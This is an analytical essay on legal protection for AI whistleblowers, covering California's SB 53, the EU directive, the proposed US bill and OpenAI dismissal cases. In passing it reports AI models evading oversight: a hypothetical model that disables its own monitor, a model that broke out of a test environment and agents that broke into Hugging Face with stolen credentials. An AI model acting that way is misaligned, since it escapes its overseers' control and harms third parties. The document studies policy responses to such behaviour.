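Fraud is relatively easy to study because it leaves records, breaks a law and usually ends in a payment. Dyck and colleagues could use settlements to separate serious allegations from frivolous ones. There is no similar test for a warning that a model might one day help someone build a weapon. If the company adds a safeguard and nothing happens, the warning may have been right or wrong.

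At least 90% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing they reported, while an AI researcher may have only a few odd test results and a suspicion. She may also have less time. Continuing wrongdoing with a known end lasted a median of three years in Beri and Baker's sample, and an AI company can train and replace several models in that time.

Rewards are the hardest part to transfer to AI, because they are paid as a percentage of a fine. Dey and colleagues put the expected reward for a False Claims Act whistleblower at about $140,000, which would cover the average loss of income for some twenty years. By contrast, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. A worker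 who reports a danger that breaks no law would get no reward, because there would be no fine. Protection from retaliation could still apply to that worker, provided the law covers dangers as well as offences.

The findings about retaliation probably carry over to AI best, since a manager's motives for punishing an employee who reports a problem don't depend much on what the problem is. One of Beri and Baker's cases is also closer to AI than any accounting fraud. David Lochridge worked for OceanGate, which built the submersible Titan. In 2018 he warned that the company had not properly tested the hull, and it fired him. He could show that the company had no good grounds for believing the hull would hold, though he could not prove that it would fail. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, but the dives continued. Titan imploded in 2023, killing all five people on board.

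### When may a worker go outside, and when must she?

A law can protect a report without settling whether the worker ought to make it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes reports made within an organisation, to a supervisory authority and to the public, and says public reports raise the most ethical questions. Philosophers often presume that public reporting is wrong unless something justifies it, because the employee breaks a confidence.

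The philosopher Richard De George gave the standard account of when an employee may report harm outside the company in his textbook *Business Ethics*. She may do so if the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public, she has told her immediate superior, and she has tried the other channels within the company, up to the board if necessary. Reporting becomes a duty only if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change and is worth the personal risk.

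In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis objected that De George's theory does not fit the facts. Whistleblowers often reveal wrongs that harm nobody in the ordinary sense, or reveal them after the harm is done, and they seldom prevent anything. In his view, the point of reporting is to avoid taking part in a wrong. He holds that a worker must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, and if she believes, justifiably and correctly, that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her own work will contribute to it if she stays silent. Defenders of De George reply that Davis has misunderstood the theory or misread the cases he uses against it.

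Suppose a researcher tests a new model before her company uses it on its own software. In 4 of 200 trials, the model switches off a program that monitors it. Colleagues suspect a fault in the test. She thinks the model is dangerous, but she can't rule out the fault, and her managers decide to go ahead.

De George would have her take the result to her manager, then to the head of safety and the board. If they all dismiss it, she may be permitted to report it outside the company, though this is doubtful on a literal reading, because his first condition requires that the company *will* do harm and she can show only that it might. She has no duty to report it, since four unexplained trials would not convince an impartial observer. The theory is weakest here because proof of this kind of danger may arrive only with the accident, so a duty that requires proof will rarely apply in time. Going through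 every internal channel also takes weeks. EBSCO's overview reports general agreement that internal channels come first, with exceptions for immediate danger and for employers who would use the delay to hide evidence.

Under Davis's theory, the engineer's duty to report depends on the company's conduct, and she may know more about that than about the model. If her managers looked at the four trials, ran more and honestly concluded that the test was faulty, their conduct is hard to call serious wrongdoing, and she has no duty to report it. If they told a regulator that the tests had found nothing, she has a duty to speak even if the model turns out to be harmless, because she knows the statement is false, can document it, and did work that it relies on. An engineer in another department who happened to see the results would have no such duty, because he contributed nothing, and that seems too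 lenient if lives are at stake.

Neither theory pays enough attention to who receives the report. Four trials in 200 are a good reason to ask a regulator with the right expertise to run the test again, even though they are a poor basis for a newspaper story. If she is wrong, a confidential report takes up some of the company's time, whereas a public one may drive away customers. So it makes sense to ask for less evidence for a report to a regulator than for one to the press. Even the engineer in the other department may be worth hearing. In a Security Magazine article about the hotline data, Welch found that second-hand reports were more credible than people had assumed.

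### Loyalty, secrets, false alarms and candour

Most whistleblowers seem to give their company some chance to act before they go outside it, which weakens the oldest objection to whistleblowing, that it is disloyal. Half of Beri and Baker's sample made their first report internally, and so did half of the False Claims Act plaintiffs in Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, an earlier draft of Dey's study. The objection has some merit, because companies depend on trust and an employee who takes every disagreement to a regulator is a bad colleague. It applies better to whistleblowers who skipped internal reporting than to whistleblowers in general, but they were more often at companies with weak governance and may have had good reason to expect nothing from an internal report.

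Trade secrets are a more serious problem in AI than in most industries, because a report might expose information that is dangerous as well as valuable. A researcher who publishes the exact method for getting past a model's safeguards warns the public but also shows criminals how to do it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recognises both risks and recommends a clear process for reporting safely. A secure channel to a regulator answers most of the objection, but it does not help if the regulator ignores the report and the worker can only turn to the press.

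False alarms are another concern. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and had to read them all. It paid awards to 47 people that year, but unrewarded tips are not necessarily false, since awards go only to people whose tips lead to a sizeable penalty, often years later. Only 30% of the False Claims Act suits in the 2019 draft ended in a settlement. However, Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous shareholder suits in healthcare, where the rewards for whistleblowers are largest, than in other industries.

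Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little damage unless they succeed. A company that expects punishment whether or not it follows the rules has less reason to follow them, so the office that sorts the tips must catch the false ones. Critics say that the SEC's office, with 30 to 50 staff, is far too small. An AI office would need people who can tell a dangerous result from a faulty test, and AI companies pay such people extremely well.

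The last objection is that protection could make teams less candid. Safety work depends on engineers writing down half-formed worries, and managers may discourage this if they expect the notes to reach a regulator. Workers already hold back for other reasons. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses self-censorship among staff who talk to outside reviewers, including staff who may fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. It suggests anonymous surveys, private interviews and a plain explanation of what employees are free to share.

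Some evidence goes against the objection. Stubben and Welch found no sign that companies with busier hotlines had more reports to regulators, and Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who had first complained internally. But Dey and colleagues had data only on complaints that ended in a lawsuit, and hotlines record only what people choose to report, so neither study would detect an engineer who had stopped putting her doubts in writing.

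## Which reports the law protects

A whistleblower law protects a report only if it meets all of that law's conditions, which cover who makes the report, what it concerns, who receives it and what the reporter believes. Two workers who report the same danger in the same words can therefore have different rights. After an employer retaliates, how much the law helps a worker also depends on who must prove why she lost her job and what a court can award her if she wins.

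AI workers often lack protection because of what they report. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of listed companies with AI products, but only if they report fraud or a breach of securities rules. The Act probably protects an engineer who reports that her company lied to investors about a model's accuracy, but probably not one who reports that the model is dangerous.

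### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private-sector workers. Congress has legislated one sector at a time, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains, and no federal whistleblower statute covers AI. State laws fill some of the gaps, but Sayidali and colleagues report that most protect only people who report legal violations. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers California's general statute the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, but it too protects only people who report legal violations.

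This is the central gap, because many of the dangers that worry AI workers break no law. In a letter that appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 campaign groups wrote that technology whistleblowers had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body that this might happen. A warning is most useful before a break-in, but the employee can then report only a risk, whereas afterwards she may be able to report an offence.

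Legislators can close the gap by protecting reports of danger even when no law has been broken. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act already does this for government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger", and New York's general whistleblower law does something similar for private-sector workers. Legislators can also put new safety duties on AI companies, which makes more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal and so extends protection to people who report them. California has done some of both, the EU relies mainly on new duties, and the bill before the US Congress relies mainly on protecting reports of danger.

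### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have extra duties.

The law helps whistleblowers mainly by creating new duties for developers, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and make no materially false statements about such risks. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that breaches any of these duties breaks the law, so any employee can report the breach under California's general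 whistleblower statute. For example, if a company skips a safety test that it promised in its plan, an employee can tell the Attorney General, and the company may not punish her for it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also put duties on frontier developers. A breach of those duties is a legal violation, and general whistleblower laws cover reports of legal violations, whatever whistleblower provisions the acts themselves contain.

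Where nobody has broken a law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", defined in the text published by FindLaw as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody knows yet how many people that includes. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a critical safety incident if it causes loss, so LawAI thinks the whole information security staff might qualify. On a stricter reading, only part of the safety team would. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility and weakened its safeguards.

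The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
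- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude much that a regulator would want to know. LawAI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate accidents at different times without meeting the single-incident rule. A cyberattack that a human directs does not count, however large it is. The worker also has to estimate how likely the harm is, how many people it would hurt, and whether it would all come from one event. LawAI expects this to deter people from reporting, and it very likely will.

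SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It gives no explicit protection for going to the press, even in an emergency, and "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but that office is not a listed recipient for a covered employee's warning about a danger that breaks no law. The Attorney General can receive such a warning, but has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law.

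Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the reporter every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any director whom the report accuses. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it. Someone with an honest hunch may therefore use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under that section if the company identifies and punishes her.

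The rules on proof are more favorable to the worker. Under the section that FindLaw reproduces, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof matters because employers can usually give another reason, as OpenAI did in January 2026 after dismissing a safety executive who had objected to a product launch.

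A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten the worker's colleagues into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. A worker who wins can also recover damages and legal fees. The state's penalty is small by comparison, at up to $10,000 per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

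### The EU directive and the AI Act

EU protection comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. *Article 87*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the AI Act, reproduces the clause that applies the directive to infringements of the Act. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, explain that this explicit coverage began on 2 August 2026. Before then, an AI worker's report had to concern an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

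The directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, job applicants, former workers and people who work for a company's suppliers, if they learned of the breach through work. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. LawAI thinks this would help in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

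To be protected, a report must concern a breach of EU law, not just a danger. The directive defines a breach broadly, including acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules, potential breaches that are very likely to occur, and attempts to hide breaches. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a general-purpose model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, which would violate Article 55 of the AI Act.

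What workers can report therefore depends on which parts of the AI Act apply at the time. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for many high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, an engineer who finds that a hiring tool marks down older applicants cannot report a breach of those duties and would need to identify another EU rule that the tool breaks.

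Reports about unreleased models are a bigger problem. The AI Act, as published on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the directive would protect someone who reports a risk that comes only from a company's internal use of a model. Outsiders know least about internal use, so they rely most on insiders to report its risks.

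A worker can choose freely between reporting inside the company and reporting to a public authority. She can also go public if she has reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. She can go public without first reporting to an authority if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if she has reason to expect retaliation or collusion between the authority and the company.

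The European Commission also launched a dedicated channel for AI at the end of November 2025, after the chairs of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommended one (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider send documents anonymously, in any EU language, to the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Staff can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the reporter is.

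Unlike California's Attorney General, the AI Office has clear powers to act on the reports it receives. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office has been able since August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to national authorities. They wrote before the AI Office opened its reporting channel, and the directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national ones. But a worker who loses her job still has to sue under national law, which varies by country. In 2024 the Commission found that several member states needed to improve their rules on retaliation and on what workers may report.

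As written, the directive is the most favourable of these laws to workers on proof. Once a worker shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation without evidence of a link between the two, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and within the directive's scope, and member states must penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods. If she wins, she is entitled to full compensation. She does not break a confidentiality agreement by disclosing what she reasonably thinks necessary to reveal the breach she is reporting, even if it includes trade secrets. No contract can waive these rights.

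### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) would give the United States its first federal protections written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with three Democrats and two other Republicans. A House companion also has sponsors from both parties. One sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities "a matter of national security" in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office.

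The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at almost any business, whatever the size of its models. It excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. A worker would need only a reasonable belief to report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

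The phrase "substantial and specific" excludes a general fear that AI is dangerous, but it does not require deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the phrase for decades and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe.

The bill also requires the reported violation to be the company's failure to respond to the danger. On a literal reading, a worker who tells her manager about a dangerous test result on the day she finds it has not reported a violation, because the company has not yet had time to respond. A court might well read the bill more generously, but Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

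Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to act. The rules on proof come from the statute that protects airline workers and resemble California's. A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court, with a jury, if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, and legal costs. A contract could not waive these rights or require arbitration.

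AIWI wants three additions: court orders that take effect before the case ends, a ban on agreements that discourage reporting, and protection for going public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The ban would fill a gap, because the bill stops a worker from signing away her rights under it but does not forbid a company from giving her an agreement that makes her think she has none. The bill also offers no financial reward, although the evidence for rewards is stronger than the evidence for protection.

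| | SB 53, reports of danger | EU directive and AI Act | S. 1792 (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Almost anyone who learned of it through work | Employees and contractors, current or former |
| **What** | Danger from a catastrophic risk: over 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Breaches of EU law, including its purpose | Federal violations, security lapses, unaddressed "substantial and specific" dangers |
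| **To whom** | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, certain colleagues | Company, authority or AI Office; the public in some cases | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, manager, certain colleagues |
| **Belief** | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| **Proof** | Worker shows the report contributed; employer must then rebut | Court presumes retaliation; employer must rebut | Much as in California |
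| **Remedy** | Damages, legal fees, early court orders | Full compensation, interim relief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |

### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

S. 1792 has made little progress as a standalone bill. In May 2026, Bill Sponsor's tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) still dated the bill's latest action to the day it was introduced, a year earlier. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

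In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried a quicker route, offering nearly identical terms as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, and members attach unrelated measures to it. This year's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes divisions on water projects and forests.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Its announcement does not mention whistleblowers. It describes the text as a product of the version the committee reported on 16 June and the version the House passed on 22 July, and refers to no version passed by the full Senate, where senators would normally vote on an amendment like this one. This suggests that the amendment's terms could have survived only if one of those two versions already contained them or the negotiators added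 them. The announcement does not establish either, so it is unconfirmed whether the terms survived, and nobody should rely on them as law.

The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues say that it and Grassley's two texts all include a reasonable-belief test, protection for internal and external reports, and a ban on forced arbitration. They praise it less than the others, calling it a step forward "to an extent", and consider S. 1792 the strongest proposal.

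### A contractor and a hospital network

Suppose a frontier developer hires a contractor to test a new model. In 6 of 20 attempts, she gets it to write working instructions for shutting down the type of network that a regional hospital group uses. She estimates that such an attack could delay emergency care, cause perhaps ten deaths and cost $80 million. The company's head of safety thanks her but decides to release the model unchanged the following week. She writes to a public authority, and the company cancels her contract.

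SB 53 does not help a contractor in California, because the state's whistleblower law covers employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would have to report without knowing whether the court would agree.

Even if she were an employee, SB 53 would not protect her report of this risk, because ten deaths and $80 million are both far below the threshold. A toll of 500 deaths would not change that, because human attackers would be directing the model, and SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if it happens without meaningful human oversight. As an employee, she would have a better chance of protection if she reported a legal violation. If the company's published plan promised to fix weaknesses of this kind before release, she could report that the company was breaking its plan. As a contractor, she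 could still send the same letter to the Attorney General, but nothing in SB 53 would stop the company from cancelling her contract over it.

If she were based in Dublin instead, the directive would cover her as a contractor. It lists the early termination of a contract for services as a form of retaliation, and Koivula and Koch say that people based in the EU are covered even under a non-EU contract. Her report would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths, but it would have to concern a breach, most obviously of the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An attack on one hospital group may not be systemic, but a method that works on every hospital with the same software is a better case. She should therefore explain how widely the software is used as well as how bad one attack would be.

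The AI Act's research exemption may mean that the company has not broken any rule while the model is still in testing. She could reply that release is a week away and the directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur. That argument seems sound, though it would be weaker if the company planned to keep the model for its own staff. She could send her results to the AI Office anonymously. If the company still identified her and cancelled her contract, it would have to prove that it had a justified reason.

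S. 1792 would suit her best. It covers contractors, and a repeatable result against a known type of network is more specific than a warning that "this model could help hackers." A threat to emergency care at several hospitals is surely substantial. The head of safety has decided to do nothing, which meets the requirement that the company failed to respond. Under the bill, she could write to a regulator or a member of Congress and, if the company retaliated, seek reinstatement and double back pay. But the bill isn't law, so it doesn't protect her today.

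Some AI whistleblowers might be better protected in New York, under its general whistleblower statute, than in California. LawAI describes the New York statute as covering contractors and reports of dangers that break no law, including significant harm to a single person.

### How broad should the standard be?

The first argument for a narrow standard is that it produces better reports. LawAI criticizes SB 53's limits but accepts that employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents are probably best placed to judge it. An office that hears mainly from them will waste less time on misread test results.

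Another advantage of a standard based on illegality is that a legislature has already decided what counts as wrong. Under a danger standard, workers, and later courts, have to judge which risks are unacceptable, and people in AI disagree sharply about that. Almost any engineer at a frontier company could describe a way its model might hurt someone. If an engineer has given such a warning, a manager who later wants to dismiss them for poor performance may have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the warning was not the reason. That burden is a real drawback unless the warning was serious enough to justify it.

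Supporters of a broad standard can answer that protecting a report does not mean endorsing it. The law only stops the employer from punishing the reporter, and the regulator can still read the report and take no action. The word "specific" also excludes the vaguest complaints. The people a narrow law leaves out are often the ones who run the tests. LawAI notes that frontier companies frequently rely on contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

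The casualty threshold is the hardest part of SB 53 to defend. The contractor knows that the model can disable a certain kind of network, but she doesn't know whether attackers will use it on one hospital or a hundred. If she were a covered employee, her rights would depend partly on that number. A flaw that first appears to be a small danger may later become a large one, and an early report is easier to act on.

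A danger standard needs a recipient with the expertise and power to act on reports, and California has not clearly provided one. It is also better to be strict about who receives a report than about how large the harm must be, because a mistaken report does more harm when made public than when sent to a regulator. The EU directive already attaches extra conditions to public disclosure, and a law with a broad danger standard could do the same.

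## What stops AI workers from reporting

A worker may decide not to report a problem even if the law protects her report. She may have signed a contract that seems to forbid it, or hold equity that the company can take back. She may expect the company to find another reason to dismiss her, or know nobody outside it who would understand the problem. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, but that may only be because its staff have talked to reporters more than others have. The cases are therefore a poor guide to which company treats dissenters worst.

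### Exit agreements and equity

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that they could not sell on an open market. Until May 2024, departing employees had 60 days to sign a release agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. If they refused, they could lose their vested (already earned) equity. Signing did not guarantee that they could cash out, because OpenAI controlled the yearly sales of this equity and could exclude former employees from them.

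Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk. Sayidali and colleagues write that the law offered him little protection and that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees who had already signed, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. It also said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it.

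OpenAI may well never have carried out the threat, but the threat could still deter workers from reporting. A worker with $2 million at stake who sees a one-in-ten chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $200,000.

The change left non-disclosure agreements in place. A former employee could now call a safety test rushed, but might still break her contract by publishing the results. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the SEC that the company's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to contact the agency, and a confidentiality agreement can count as obstruction. Senator Grassley then wrote to OpenAI about the complaint, and Warren and Trahan, both Democrats in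 Congress, questioned the company's whistleblower protections in a separate letter.

### What the "Right to Warn" signers wanted

Kokotajlo was one of the 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn* in June 2024. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) sums up their aim as letting researchers raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

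- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested equity for such criticism;
- an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise;
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

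In the last and most far-reaching commitment, the signers wanted staff to remain free to go public until an adequate anonymous channel existed. Once it did, they accepted that staff should try it first. A company could reasonably object that each worker would decide for herself whether the channel was adequate and which secrets to release.

Platformer complained that the signers gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. Their confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, but readers still could not judge how serious the problem was.

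### Proving why someone lost her job

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Demand Progress. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. She denies discriminating against him.

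Outsiders can't tell who is right. The timing fits retaliation, but people who object to launches can also mistreat colleagues, and OpenAI could hardly ignore a credible complaint just because the accused had recently criticised a product. It would help to know whether the complaint came before or after her objection, and how the company had treated other managers accused of something similar. Nearly all of that evidence is in OpenAI's files.

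Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost no one can prove retaliation in such a case. This is a little too strong in California, where the law can shift the burden of proof to the employer. But the worker must first show that her objection was a protected report, which is harder. Harm to individual ChatGPT users is far below SB 53's catastrophic threshold, so she would need reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break some other law. A warning that safeguards are too weak may or may not meet that standard.

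Her former colleagues also have to guess the reason. If they guess retaliation, they will be more careful about objecting to the next launch, even if the discrimination complaint was genuine.

### Three researchers and an outside safety group

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The dispute over their dismissal is mostly about whom AI workers may talk to.

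In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

The inquiry into the three seems to have started instead with an article that The Information, a technology news site, published on 1 September about the technique behind Astra, OpenAI's new model. AI models often write out their reasoning in steps, which people or monitoring software can read for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Astra's design reportedly improved performance but made the steps less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's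 *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Journal's later reporting. Its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It suspected the three of passing him details of OpenAI's model designs.

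In its first public explanation, OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

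Each researcher reports a different reason. Their accounts come from their letter and social media posts, which Forlini, ABC News and Koch (2026) quote. Koch wrote *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | Technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
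| **Wang** | Programme manager on the safety team | She opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| **Balesni** | Hugging Face investigation; a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material |

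Korbak adds that OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking to The Information or acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, and to protect open disagreement. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or cutting auditors' access.

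OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. It fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming memo with three outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. The only line OpenAI specifically objected to was about planning for AGI, or human-level AI, in 2027–2028, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. Like Balesni, Aschenbrenner thought he had removed the sensitive material, but the company later disagreed.

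Getting permission first doesn't always help either. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a man whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. The agency approved his blog and then let him go.

### Should the law protect reports to private groups?

In a post quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, wrote that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their own company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation, and thought that such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected. He declined to judge the OpenAI dismissals because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom.

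There are good reasons to agree with him. A private group cannot order a company to fix anything, and it may have no duty to keep the company's secrets unless it has signed an agreement. A rival or a foreign government could exploit leaked details of a model's design, whatever the source. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spies, since the authorities had just arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

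Koch, Turner and Scorah disagree, arguing that a company that polices itself will share only what it wants to. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept another incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. On 12 September, Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits AI companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals came two days after that.

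This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary disclosure. It gives less support to the three researchers, because a company that is slow to admit incidents may still have staff who mishandle secrets. The writers also help AI whistleblowers, so they know such cases well but are not neutral about them.

Representative Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers, and on 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason for dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. No reply seems to have been made public by early December.

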